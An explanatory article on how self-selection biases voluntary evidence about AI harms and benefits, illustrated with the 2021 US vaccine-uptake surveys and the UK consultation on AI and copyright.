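# Selection effects in voluntary evidence about AI harms and benefits

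## Who ends up in evidence that people volunteer

A selection effect is an error that arises when a case's chance of entering the evidence depends on what someone wants to measure. When people or organisations decide for themselves whether to take part, the selection is called self-selection. A patient who has had a bad reaction to a drug has more reason to write to the regulator than one who felt nothing, so anyone who judged the drug by those letters would think it worse than it is.

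Much of the public evidence about the harms and benefits of artificial intelligence comes from people and companies who chose to speak, mostly without being required to. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide fell outside any framework for reporting incidents.

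The evidence comes from several sources. In a public consultation, a government publishes a proposal and anyone who wants to can reply. User surveys and interviews collect answers from the customers of a product who choose to respond. Researchers recruit volunteers for experiments on AI tools, and people who dislike the conditions can decline. Incident databases collect accounts, mostly from the news, of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, so the flaws reported depend on who thinks the money is worth the work. A red team is a group whose job is to make a system fail so that its makers can find the weaknesses before others do.

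### Terms

The target population is the whole set of people, uses or events that a claim is about. The choice of population can greatly change the reported rate of harm. Suppose 1,000 people each hold 50 conversations with a chatbot, and 100 of those people are harmed, once each. Then 10% of users were harmed, and harm occurred in 0.2% of conversations. Both figures are correct, and a headline could use either.

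Prevalence is the share of the target population in which something is true. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a public health text, states that everyone in the numerator must also be in the denominator. A count of complaints alone doesn't meet this requirement because it lacks a denominator, which is the number of people who could have complained.

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, measured for example in users, conversations or miles driven. It is the denominator in a rate of harm. Without it, a large number of reports could mean that a product is dangerous or just that many people use it.

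Response propensity is the chance that a given person or event ends up in the data. Nobody can observe it directly, since a person either answers or does not, and it usually depends on several steps. Bethlehem (2012) explains in *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity* that to answer an open web questionnaire, a person must know that it exists, have internet access, visit the site and decide to fill it in. An AI incident must pass through more steps, from somebody noticing the harm to an editor accepting the report.

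### One set of users, two opposite answers

An invented example shows how much people's propensity to reply can alone change a survey's result. An AI assistant has 1,000 users, and 100 of them have been harmed through using it, so the true prevalence is 10%. The company sends all 1,000 a questionnaire, and everyone who replies tells the truth.

Suppose first that harmed users are angry and want to be heard. Of the 100 harmed users, 30% answer, giving 30 replies. Of the other 900, 5% answer, giving 45. The company receives 75 replies, and 40% of them report harm, which is four times the true rate of 10%.

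Now suppose that most of the harmed users have stopped using the product. Only 2% of the harmed users answer, which makes 2 replies, while 10% of the contented majority answer, which makes 90. Only 2 of the 92 replies, or about 2%, then report harm, although the true rate is 10%.

Readers could not detect the difference from the number of replies. The company received more replies in the second case, and the response rate was somewhat higher. A reader who saw only that survey would conclude that the assistant was nearly harmless.

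Surveys inside a product inherently overrepresent people who kept using it. This second case is less intuitive than the first, because people tend to expect complainers to dominate. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) describes one such survey, whose designers wanted to learn about everyone active over six months but drew their sample from people active in a single month. Frequent users were therefore more likely to get the questionnaire, and people who had never taken up the product could not get it. About 0.6% of those sampled responded.

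The same arithmetic applies to benefits. A survey overstates the benefit if enthusiasts are especially likely to answer, and understates it if satisfied users are too busy to respond.

### The size of the error

Statisticians have a compact expression for what happened in both cases:

**volunteers' average − population average = covariance of propensity and quantity ÷ mean propensity**

The "quantity" is whatever the survey measures. For a yes-or-no matter such as harm, it is 1 for a harmed user and 0 for anyone else, so its average is the prevalence of harm. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero when they have no linear relation.

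Each person counts in the volunteers' average in proportion to their chance of answering, or propensity. The expected result is therefore the average of propensity times quantity, divided by the average propensity. Subtracting the population average leaves the covariance of propensity and quantity, divided by the average propensity.

With the angry users, the mean propensity is 0.075. The average of propensity times harm is 0.030, because 100 people in 1,000 contribute 0.30 each and the rest contribute nothing. The product of the two averages is 0.075 × 0.10, or 0.0075. The covariance is the difference, 0.0225, and dividing it by 0.075 gives an error of 0.30, or 30 percentage points, from 10% to 40%. With the departed users, the covariance is −0.0072 and the mean propensity is 0.092, so the error is −7.8 percentage points.

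Bethlehem gives this formula for self-selected samples as an approximation, because propensities are only probabilities and the people who reply vary from one attempt to the next. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces each person's propensity with 1 if that person is in the data and 0 if not. The equation is then an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly for any dataset, however the data were collected. In practice, though, computing the covariance requires knowing the answers of people who didn't respond.

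For most voluntary evidence, an analyst can make a case for the direction of the selection error from what is known about who had a reason to speak, even when the size of the error is unknown. The volunteers' average is too high if people with more of what is being measured are more likely to appear in the data, and too low if they are less likely to.

### Why more responses do not help

The formula doesn't include the number of responses. If the assistant had a million users with the same habits, the company would collect 75,000 replies instead of 75, and 40% of them would still report harm. A bigger sample reduces only the random scatter around that wrong figure, so, as Meng warns, more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

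A higher response rate does not help by itself either. Suppose the company sends reminders and doubles everyone's propensity to respond, to 60% of the harmed and 10% of the unharmed. It now gets 150 replies, of which 60 report harm. The result is still 40%, because the covariance and the mean propensity have both doubled. If the reminders affect only the harmed, so that 60% of them answer against 5% of the unharmed, the figure rises to 57%. The US National Academies raised this possibility for household surveys, noting that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people may increase the bias on some estimates. Reminders fix the problem only if they bring in more of the people who were underrepresented, in this case the unharmed. If 30% of both groups answered, the survey would give the correct 10%.

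This is why a small random sample can give a more accurate estimate than a large voluntary one. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred. Random selection is like stirring because it stops people's chance of entering the sample from depending on their answer.

A low response rate makes larger errors possible. Bethlehem compares a typical random-sample survey by the Dutch statistical office, with a response rate of around 60%, to a Dutch web survey that about 170,000 people, or 1.3% of the adult population, filled in during 2006. The largest possible error was more than ten times as great for the web survey. This worst case is extreme, since for a yes-or-no question it would require everybody with the trait to answer and nobody else to. The comparison therefore doesn't estimate the actual error.

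Evidence from random-sample surveys suggests that low response rates need not lead to the worst-case bias. *Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) examined 776 European surveys carried out between 1999 and 2020 and found that response rates fell without a matching rise in bias. It also notes that earlier reviews disagree about whether low response and bias go together. The paper tested for bias using respondents' sex, which probably has only a modest effect on whether someone answers a general social survey. Being harmed by a product has a much larger effect on whether someone answers a questionnaire about that product, and an open survey does not start with a random sample.

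If the company knew the propensities, it could correct the error by counting each harmed respondent 1/0.30 times and each of the others 1/0.05 times, which would recover the totals of 100 harmed users and 900 others. This is the idea behind weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population totals. In practice, the known totals cover traits such as age, sex and region. Weighting by them removes the error only to the extent that harmed and unharmed people of the same age, sex and region are equally likely to answer.

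### Existence, prevalence and trend

People use voluntary evidence to judge whether a harm exists, how common it is, and whether it is growing. Selection distorts these judgments to very different degrees.

Volunteered reports are strongest as evidence that a harm can happen. One well-documented case proves this, however unusual the person who reported it. But the case has to be genuine, and reporting systems often accept accounts that nobody has checked.

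The absence of reports proves much less. If 100 users were harmed and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, there would still be a 13% chance of no reports. Where victims are even less likely to report harm, or do not know that an AI system was involved, the absence of reports provides almost no reassurance.

The covariance fully affects estimates of prevalence, and a count of reports also lacks a denominator. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. Medicine has had the same gap for much longer. The US drug regulator, the FDA, collects reports of side effects from patients, doctors and others, and warns on its public dashboard that the reports cannot establish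 how often side effects occur.

Trends can be easier to estimate because an error that stays the same from year to year sometimes cancels out of a comparison. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods, on the condition that the biases are stable. But they point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report, how much exposure there is, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, so a change in any of these can change the total.

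In the earlier example, 100 users were harmed in the assistant's first year and 30 of them reported it. In the second year the assistant is safer but has 3,000 users, and 5% of them, or 150 people, are harmed. A newspaper has also run a story about it, and the share of harmed users who report rises from 30% to 60%. The company therefore receives 90 reports, three times as many as in the first year, even though the risk to each user has halved.

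The invented newspaper story is plausible. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* lists publicity and the time a product has been on the market among the factors that influence whether anyone reports an event. Both change quickly for AI products, so anyone who assumes a stable bias needs to justify it each time. The total burden can also grow while a product becomes safer to use, as it did in the example, from 100 people to 150.

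### Errors that selection does not explain

Everyone in the invented example told the truth and understood the question. Real respondents don't always do either, and the resulting errors are distinct from selection effects even when both occur in the same survey.

People who take part can give wrong answers because they forget, exaggerate, feel ashamed, or fail to recognise what happened to them. If all 1,000 users replied, there would be no selection, but if 40 of the 100 harmed users did not realise that the assistant had misled them, the survey would still show 6% of users harmed instead of 10%. Meng's equation describes the error in an estimate only if the recorded values can be trusted. Meng regards the problem as much harder when they cannot, because solving it takes knowledge of the subject and assumptions about how people answer.

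Question wording also causes error. "Has the assistant ever given you bad advice?" and "Did you lose money in the past month by following its advice?" will produce different numbers from the same people on the same day, and reporting both as "harm" mixes two quantities. Requiring every user to answer would remove the selection effect but would not fix wrong answers or a bad question.

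## Two large vaccination surveys checked against the official count

Analysts can rarely compute the selection error in a survey. In early 2021 they could do so for surveys asking American adults whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses that states reported. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count from January to May.

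A group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest survey, Delphi-Facebook, with Facebook, which showed an invitation each day to a random sample of its active users. For the Household Pulse, the US Census Bureau texted or emailed a random sample of households from the roughly 81% of addresses for which it had a phone number or email. For the Axios-Ipsos poll, the polling firm Ipsos questioned members of a standing panel it had recruited by post, and supplied a tablet and internet access to those who had none. Unlike an open web questionnaire, all three therefore began with a random draw, and self-selection occurred when people decided whether to take part.

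| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | about 250,000 a week | about 75,000 every two weeks | about 1,000 a wave |
| Share of invited people who took part | about 1% | 6–8% | about 50% |
| Traits used for weighting | age, gender, state, other traits known to Facebook | age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, state, household size | age, gender, education, race, region, urban or rural area, income, and party in 6 of 11 waves |
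| Error in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

Both large surveys overestimated vaccine uptake. Their published margins of error were tiny, and Delphi-Facebook's were too small to see on a graph. The Axios-Ipsos survey's margins were much wider and included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

The CDC's count also had errors, since late reports from the states typically raised a day's figure by about 5%. Bradley and colleagues used the corrected series and tested how their results would change if it were still off by 5% in either direction. Delphi-Facebook's error would then be between 14 and 20 percentage points, so errors in the count can't plausibly explain the gap between the survey and the count.

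The success of Axios-Ipsos doesn't mean that small surveys are more reliable, because two of the three other small or medium online polls that the paper checked also missed the official figure. The 50% participation rate also somewhat overstates participation, because it covers only people who had already agreed to join the panel.

### Meng's identity

The covariance formula for selection error can be rewritten to separate the quality of a dataset from its size. Let N be the number of people in the population and n the number in the data. Let R be 1 for a person in the data and 0 for anyone else, and let Y be 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for an unvaccinated one. Meng's derivation has four steps.

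1. The error is the covariance of R and Y divided by the average of R, and that average is n/N.
2. A covariance equals the correlation of two quantities, written ρ, multiplied by the standard deviation of each. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.
3. A quantity that is 1 for a share p of people and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). For R the share is n/N, so its standard deviation is √(n(N − n))/N.
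4. Dividing that by n/N leaves √((N − n)/n). Writing σ for the standard deviation of Y gives the identity:

**error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ**

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The middle factor depends only on the share of the population that the data cover. The last factor reflects how much people differ in vaccination status, and would be zero if everyone had the same status.

In the invented survey of 1,000 assistant users, 75 replied, and angry users were the most likely to reply. For this survey, ρ is 0.285, the middle factor is 3.51 and σ is 0.3. Their product is 0.30, the 30-point error found earlier.

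For Delphi-Facebook in May, N was about 255 million adults and n about 250,000, so the middle factor was about 32. With uptake near 60%, σ was about 0.49. An error of 0.17 implies a ρ of about 0.011, if we ignore the effect of weighting on n. That correlation is negligible by ordinary standards, but it is more than a hundred times the ρ that a random sample of the same population would typically have, which is about 1/√N, or 0.00006.

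### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate as the data in hand. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m, provided m is a small part of the population. Setting that equal to the error in Meng's identity and solving for m gives:

**effective sample size = n ÷ ((N − n) × ρ²)**

For Delphi-Facebook in May, this comes to about 8. Bradley and colleagues, who also account for the weights, put it below 10 in April. By this measure, a quarter of a million responses a week were about as informative about national uptake as a random sample of ten adults.

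Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election, in which polls underestimated support for Donald Trump. Meng guesses that all the late polls together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If the electorate was evenly split, and 0.95% of Trump's supporters told a pollster their plans, against 1.05% of everyone else, Trump's share among the responses would be 47.5% instead of 50%. That difference of a tenth of a percentage point in response rates makes ρ about −0.005. Since N − n is 99 times n, the effective sample size is 1 ÷ (99 × 0.005²), or about 400.

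The usual formula would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point for 2.3 million responses and about 5 points for 400 random responses. Meng took the value of −0.005 from a large election survey whose results could be compared with the actual vote in each state. The state correlations centred close to −0.005 for Trump's supporters and near zero for Hillary Clinton's, so the survey measured Clinton's support much better than Trump's.

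A poll with an effective sample size of 400 still differs from a random sample of 400 in how its errors average out. Random samples err in both directions, so averaging many of them would bring the estimate close to the truth, whereas averaging many polls that all miss the same people would leave their shared error in place.

### Whether size makes bias worse

Bradley and colleagues write that small biases are "compounded" as sample size increases. Some statisticians accept their findings but have objected to the word, because a smaller Delphi-Facebook survey would have been just as biased.

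The identity supports the objection. A larger n would make the error smaller if ρ stayed fixed, but it doesn't when a pollster simply invites more people. If Facebook had invited a hundredth as many users and they had behaved the same way, n would have been 2,500 and the middle factor ten times larger. But the correlation would have been a tenth as large, because so few people, vaccinated or not, would have been in the data, and the error would still have been 17 points.

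As a survey gets larger, its bias grows relative to its stated margin of error. If the truth is 50% and a survey's estimate is biased 4 points too high, 250 responses give a margin of about 6 points, so the reported range will usually include the truth. With 250,000 responses, the margin is 0.2 points and the range will practically never include it. The authors' wording is defensible in this sense, because bias makes up more of the total error as random error shrinks.

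### How weighting is meant to repair a sample

The simplest correction is post-stratification. An analyst divides respondents into groups whose true sizes are known from a census, averages the answers in each group, and weights each average by the group's share of the population. If graduates are 30% of adults but 50% of respondents, their answers still count for 30% of the result. An analyst who knows only separate totals, such as the number of people at each education level and in each ethnic group, can use a related method called raking, which adjusts the weights repeatedly until they match every total. The Household Pulse used raking in its last step.

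Propensity weighting gives each respondent a weight of one divided by their chance of responding, like the correction for the invented survey. The true chances are unknown, so an analyst estimates them from traits known for both respondents and non-respondents. Facebook could do this because it knew the age and gender of users who ignored the invitation. When the chances are small, a small error in the estimate can change the weight a lot. Someone with an estimated chance of 0.1% counts as 1,000 people, but would count as only 500 if the estimate were 0.2%.

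Multilevel regression with post-stratification is used when some groups contain few or no respondents. Fifty states, two sexes, four age bands and four levels of education make 1,600 groups, so a poll of 1,000 people leaves many empty. The analyst fits a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from these traits and moves the estimate for a group with few respondents towards those for similar groups. The analyst then multiplies each group's predicted average by its share of the population and adds up the results, as in ordinary post-stratification. Bradley and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind might produce usable state estimates from a small, good survey, but they leave open whether those estimates would be better than those from a large, biased one.

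Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can sway the result. The Household Pulse's weights varied so much that its 75,000 responses gave only about as much precision as 16,000 equally weighted ones, even before accounting for bias. Removing the bias would have justified this loss of precision, but the weights did not remove it.

All of these methods assume, as noted earlier, that within each group the people who answer resemble those who don't. Multilevel regression gives more sensible estimates than simple weighting for groups with few respondents, but it still estimates each group's views from the members who responded. If graduates who ignore surveys are vaccinated less often than graduates who answer them, none of these methods can detect the difference from the responses.

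### Where the assumption failed

Education shows how far weighting could correct the sample. Delphi-Facebook didn't weight by education, and people with a high school education or less were 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), an earlier version of the Bradley paper, also breaks down vaccination by education for late March.

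| Education | Share of Delphi-Facebook sample | Share of US adults | Vaccinated: Delphi-Facebook | Vaccinated: Household Pulse | Vaccinated: Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 21% | 39% | 40% | 39% | 28% |
| Some college | 36% | 30% | 52% | 44% | 36% |
| Four-year degree | 25% | 19% | 62% | 54% | 36% |
| Postgraduate degree | 18% | 11% | 73% | 67% | 56% |

Weighting Delphi-Facebook's vaccination rates for four education groups by each group's share of the survey gives about 56% vaccinated, while weighting them by each group's share of the population gives about 52%. Post-stratifying by education would therefore have lowered the estimate by about 4 points. The survey's state estimates were on average 16 points above the official ones at the time, so most of the error came from other sources.

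Much of the error in Delphi-Facebook's estimate appears to lie within education groups. At every level of education, its respondents were more often vaccinated than those of Axios-Ipsos, by between 12 and 26 points. Some of that difference has other causes. The Axios-Ipsos wave ended five days earlier, during a fast vaccination campaign, and had only 995 respondents, so its subgroup estimates are noisy. It also worded the question differently, asking whether respondents knew anyone who had been vaccinated and offering "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers.

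The Household Pulse is stronger evidence because it did weight by education. In late March, only 14% of its respondents had a high school education or less, and weighting raised that share to 39%, the same as in the population. It also weighted by race, age, sex and state. Its vaccination estimate should have been close to the official count if respondents had answered truthfully and resembled other people in the same demographic groups, but in May it was 14 points too high.

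Bradley and colleagues suggest that the weights may have left out two relevant traits, political party and rural residence. Party was related both to vaccination and to answering surveys, but the Census Bureau is not allowed to ask about it, and no agreed figure exists for the partisanship of all adults. People in rural areas were less often vaccinated and less likely to have internet access at home, and neither big survey weighted by location within states. Distrust of government could also have led the same people to refuse both a vaccine and a government questionnaire, but neither survey could have weighted by distrust because no census measures it.

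Recruitment seems to have mattered more than the choice of weights. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave from March by only age and gender, as Delphi-Facebook did, its estimate rose from 36% to 37%. The official figure was 35%, and Delphi-Facebook's estimate for the period was 46%, so the two surveys still differed by 9 points when weighted alike. The 21 people in that wave to whom Ipsos had given internet access were 24 points less likely to be vaccinated than the other panel members, but there were so few of them that leaving them out raised the estimate by only half a point.

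From June 2021, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC weighted its COVID-19 surveys to the CDC's count, so its vaccination figure matched that count by definition. This weighting may also improve the answers to related questions, such as why people refused vaccination. But it requires an official total for the thing being measured, which surveys of AI's harms and benefits do not have.

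### What the biased survey could still do

Delphi-Facebook's operators designed it to spot sudden local rises in symptoms, not to measure national vaccine uptake. They advised analysts to concentrate on change over time because they expected errors to stay roughly constant over short periods. Replying to a preprint of the Bradley paper, two of the operators argued that no single number can describe how good a survey is for every purpose (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021, *Big data, big problems*).

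The survey exaggerated the national rise in vaccination, because its overestimate grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 by May. This could have happened without any change in people's response habits. In January, eligibility rules largely decided who was vaccinated, and health workers and the elderly came first. By May every adult could get a vaccine, so personal choice mattered much more. If people who refused vaccines also tended to ignore surveys, the correlation between vaccination and response would have grown. A survey's bias can therefore change because the thing being measured has changed, even when its methods and respondents have not.

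Reinhart and Tibshirani's defence is better for comparisons between states. In March the survey's ranking of states by uptake had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. By May the correlation was 0.78. In their simulations, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states equally well for the week of 27 March, when states were hard to tell apart, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. An effective sample size of 10 cannot apply to this task, since a sample that small could not rank fifty states.

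The two results are compatible because a survey that overestimates vaccination by a similar amount everywhere will get the national figure wrong but still rank places largely correctly. However, researchers needed the official count to show that the bias was similar enough across states. Bradley and colleagues argue that anyone who uses an unrepresentative survey for research should have to provide similar evidence for their own question.

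### Bounds that assume nothing about the silent

Without an official count, an analyst can still work out how much the non-respondents could change the result. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) sets out the calculation for election polls. Suppose a pollster invites a large random sample, 15% respond, and 60% of those say yes. The respondents who said yes are 0.15 × 0.60, or 9%, of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from 9%, if the 85% who didn't respond would all have said no, to 9% + 85%, or 94%, if they would all have said yes.

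The data alone allow any figure from 9% to 94%. The width of the range always equals the share who did not respond, so collecting more responses at the same rate does not narrow it. *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination from 2021 to 2023* reports a response rate of 7.4% for the Household Pulse wave that ended on 10 May 2021, so the range for that wave would be about 93 points wide whatever people answered.

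Dominitz and Manski apply this to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from summer 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%, and reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54% preferred Trump, and the worst-case range for that share is about 1% to 99%.

The bounds allow for the possibility that all the silent voters supported one candidate, though nobody believes they did. This shows how much of a precise-looking estimate comes from an assumption about people who never answered. An analyst can then state a weaker assumption and see how much it narrows the bounds. If between 40% and 70% of the non-respondents in the first example would have said yes, the true share lies between 43% and 68.5%. Readers who doubt either figure can substitute their own.

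*Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (Andridge, 2023) tested a method that lies between ordinary weighting and the worst case. The method uses age, gender, education, race and ethnicity to predict how likely each respondent is to be vaccinated, then compares the respondents' average prediction with the population average. If respondents come disproportionately from highly vaccinated groups, the method treats this as a sign that they are also more likely to be vaccinated than others in their own groups.

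The analyst cannot tell from the data how much more, so they try a range of assumptions. These run from response depending only on the traits that the weights already cover, which is the usual assumption, to response depending on vaccination itself. The corrections differ more across this range when the traits predict vaccination poorly. If the correlation between predicted and actual vaccination is 0.5, the correction is four times as large at the vaccination end as at the other (on the model's underlying scale). If the correlation is 0.25, it is sixteen times as large.

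Andridge's ranges contained the official figure in every wave of both surveys, while the surveys' own margins of error did so only twice. The middle of the range was close to the official figure throughout for Delphi-Facebook, but too low in the early waves of the Household Pulse, when that survey's bias was smaller. Andridge ran this test after the official figures were known, but the method needs only the survey responses and census figures, which analysts usually have from the start. The surveys' estimates of vaccine hesitancy, which has no official count, appeared from this method to be 7 to 9 points too low on average, but the ranges were 30 to 40 points wide.

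The visible traits always determine the direction of the correction, which is a risk in other settings. Suppose a survey of chatbot users drew mostly on groups that are rarely harmed, but within each group, people who had been harmed were the most eager to answer. The method would then raise an estimate of harm that was already too high.

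## The UK consultation on AI and copyright

Unlike the two large vaccination surveys, a public consultation does not start with a random sample. In December 2024 the UK's Labour government opened a consultation on whether AI companies should need permission to train their models on books, music, pictures and other copyrighted works. It ran for ten weeks. Some news outlets later presented the result as the opinion of the British public.

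Training a model usually involves copying a very large number of works. UK law generally requires permission from the right holder, meaning whoever owns the copyright, unless an exception applies. Large AI firms told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States, where developers argue that the law allows such copying. The government asked for views on four options:

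- Option 0 would leave the law unchanged.
- Option 1 would strengthen copyright, so that developers need a licence in all cases.
- Option 2 would create a broad exception for data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of data, which would include AI training.
- Option 3 would create a similar exception but let right holders opt out by marking their works in a way that machines can read. Developers would also have to be more open about their training data.

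The government preferred option 3.

### Two counts of the responses

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email. Officials published two tallies of what respondents preferred. The first, in the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), covered only responses made through the online form. For the second, in March 2026, officials also tried to record the preferences of people who had replied by email.

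| | Online form only | Online form and email |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1: licensing in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Option 0: no change | 7% | 10% |
| Option 3: exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| Option 2: exception without opt-out | 0.5% | very few |

Emails made up only an eighth of the responses, but including them lowered support for option 1 by seven points. If both columns are shares of all responses, only about 30% of the emails were for option 1, and about as many were for option 0. Many of the rest probably stated no preference, since people who emailed had no box to tick. The difference between options 0 and 1 is also smaller than it looks, because many supporters of option 1 were content with existing copyright law and mainly wanted help enforcing it, and supporters of both options generally wanted developers to obtain licences.

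In February 2025 a minister promised the House of Lords "a fuller breakdown of the types of respondent", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. The overview of the March 2026 report describes the mix of respondents without giving numbers. Most responses reflected the views of right holders and the creative industries, and many of these came from individuals. Fewer reflected the views of the technology sector. In its December statement, the UK government warned that the distribution of preferences "partly reflects the large response" from creators. It also said that most creative respondents wanted licensing in all cases, while most technology respondents favoured option 2 or 3.

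These descriptions set a rough upper limit on the technology sector's share. Options 2 and 3 together received 3.5% of the online responses, or about 350. If more than half of the technology respondents who used the form chose one of those options, there were at most about 700 of them, or 7% of the total.

### From respondents to "the public"

The headline of TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* said that just 3% of the public agreed with the government. MusicRadar's *The government must now unilaterally drop its anti-creator, anti-business proposal* said that the UK public backed tougher laws, and applied the 88% to all 11,500 responses instead of only the online ones. Both articles also included information that undermines their claims about the public. TechRadar called the result a triumph for a campaign by writers' unions, music groups and visual artists,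 and MusicRadar mentioned that the creative and technology sectors had disagreed. IPWatchdog's headline, *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025), correctly attributed the view to respondents instead.

People were much more likely to respond to this consultation if they stood to lose a lot. An illustrator who expects AI companies to use her pictures without payment has a strong reason to spend an evening on a form with more than 40 questions. An office worker who would be slightly worse off if some AI tools came late to the UK has almost no reason to, and may never hear of the consultation. As the trade publication Complete Music Update (2025) observed, there are also many more interested individuals and organisations on the creative side than on the technology side. The 88% therefore probably overstates public support for compulsory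 licensing, although the consultation cannot show by how much.

### Counting each type of respondent equally

One response to the imbalance is to give each type of respondent the same total weight, so that a large group can't outvote a small one. The government's description doesn't include the numbers this requires, so the groups below are invented, but they are consistent with the published online totals and with what the government wrote about each sector.

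| Invented group | Responses | For licensing in all cases | For either exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative industries | 9,300 | 93% | 0.2% |
| Technology sector | 400 | 20% | 60% |
| Researchers, museums and other AI users | 300 | 30% | 30% |
| All responses | 10,000 | 88% | 3.5% |

If the three groups count equally, support for licensing in all cases falls from 88% to 48%, and support for an exception rises from 3.5% to 30%. But if the analyst treats individual creators and creative companies as separate groups, and each has the same views as the combined group, then weighting the four groups equally puts support for licensing at 59%. Whether a majority supports licensing therefore depends on how the analyst draws the categories, even when no respondent's answer changes.

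Equal weights might suit a government that wants to give each sector's case equal attention, but they do not estimate public opinion, because technology workers do not make up a third of British adults. An analyst could instead weight each group by its true share of the adult population. Most of the weight would then fall on people who neither own valuable copyrights nor build AI systems, and very few of them replied. Weighting also usually assumes that respondents resemble the members of their group who did not reply, which is hard to believe of the few people who completed the form despite having no stake in copyright.

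### What polls of the public asked

A poll can reach people who would never answer a consultation, but its result depends on the question. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, a publisher, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,221 adults. The trade outlet InPublishing reported in *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* that 67% wanted companies to pay for the creators' content they had used and 9% did not.

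The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, commissioned a poll with a different emphasis. According to CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026), voters supported letting AI models learn from "publicly available online content", such as websites, blogs and news articles, by a margin of 14 percentage points. Among people who used AI, the margin was 37 points.

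Both results can be true, because a person may be happy for a model to learn from public web pages and also think that its maker should pay the creators. Each sponsor asked about the part of the issue on which the public was likely to agree with it. We can't infer from either result how people would choose between the government's four options, so neither can confirm or refute the 88%. The Cambridge poll does suggest that many people outside the creative industries share the creators' view on payment.

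YouGov has also asked its own question about when AI companies should be allowed to "scrape" content from publishers and artists to teach their models to create similar content. YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2024) reports the answers of 5,406 British adults, polled two months before the consultation opened. YouGov put the same question to 9,816 adults in March 2026, a year after the consultation closed. The share choosing each of the five answers changed by no more than four percentage points between the two polls. The intervening campaign brought thousands of people to the consultation but does not seem to have changed the wider public's views much.

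### Campaigns, templates and machine-written replies

That campaign was large. *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, described sustained opposition led by prominent figures in the creative industries. Musicians released an album of near-silent recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Its track titles together spelled out a protest against the government's plan. There were smaller efforts too. Days before the deadline, *UK Govt consultation on AI and Copyright*, a post on a forum for users of writing software, urged members to respond, out of concern that the government would otherwise hear mainly from people invested in the AI industry or corporate publishing.

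Campaigners also distributed template letters and ready-made answers to the online form. More than 3,000 responses used them, and officials counted each one separately. If all 3,000 came through the online form and supported option 1, removing them would lower its share from 88% to about 83%. The templates therefore explain little of the majority, and most of the imbalance comes from who decided to reply.

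How to count template responses depends on what the reader wants to know. Three thousand people who send the same letter all hold that view strongly enough to act, which matters to a politician judging the strength of opposition. But they give an official looking for reasons only one set of arguments. A response from a membership organisation, by contrast, represents many members but counts only once in the tally. The British Copyright Council's *BCC Copyright and AI Submission* represents bodies from across the creative industries, and techUK's submission represents companies from across the technology sector.

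Some duplication is accidental. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in May 2025 a minister gave the total as 11,587 responses but explained that a few emails only added evidence to an online response. The final total was 67 lower.

AI-written submissions make duplicates harder to find, because a language model can express the same argument in thousands of ways. When a real person asks a chatbot to draft a letter and agrees with the result, the letter is much like a template. If someone invents the senders, the number of responses no longer measures even how many people cared. Surveys have the same problem when AI systems answer them. Reading every response does not reliably solve these problems, and it is expensive. The UK government promised that humans would read all the responses without using AI, and assigned about 80 officials to do so, or roughly 144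 responses each.

In 2020 the same office, the UK Intellectual Property Office, spent twelve weeks asking for views on AI and intellectual property, including patents and trade marks as well as copyright. It received 92 responses from what the UK government described as a range of intellectual property owners and users, including firms and individuals that produced AI technology. The 2024 consultation drew 125 times as many responses. By then, image and text generators were in wide use, and creators faced a specific proposal that they expected to cost them money.

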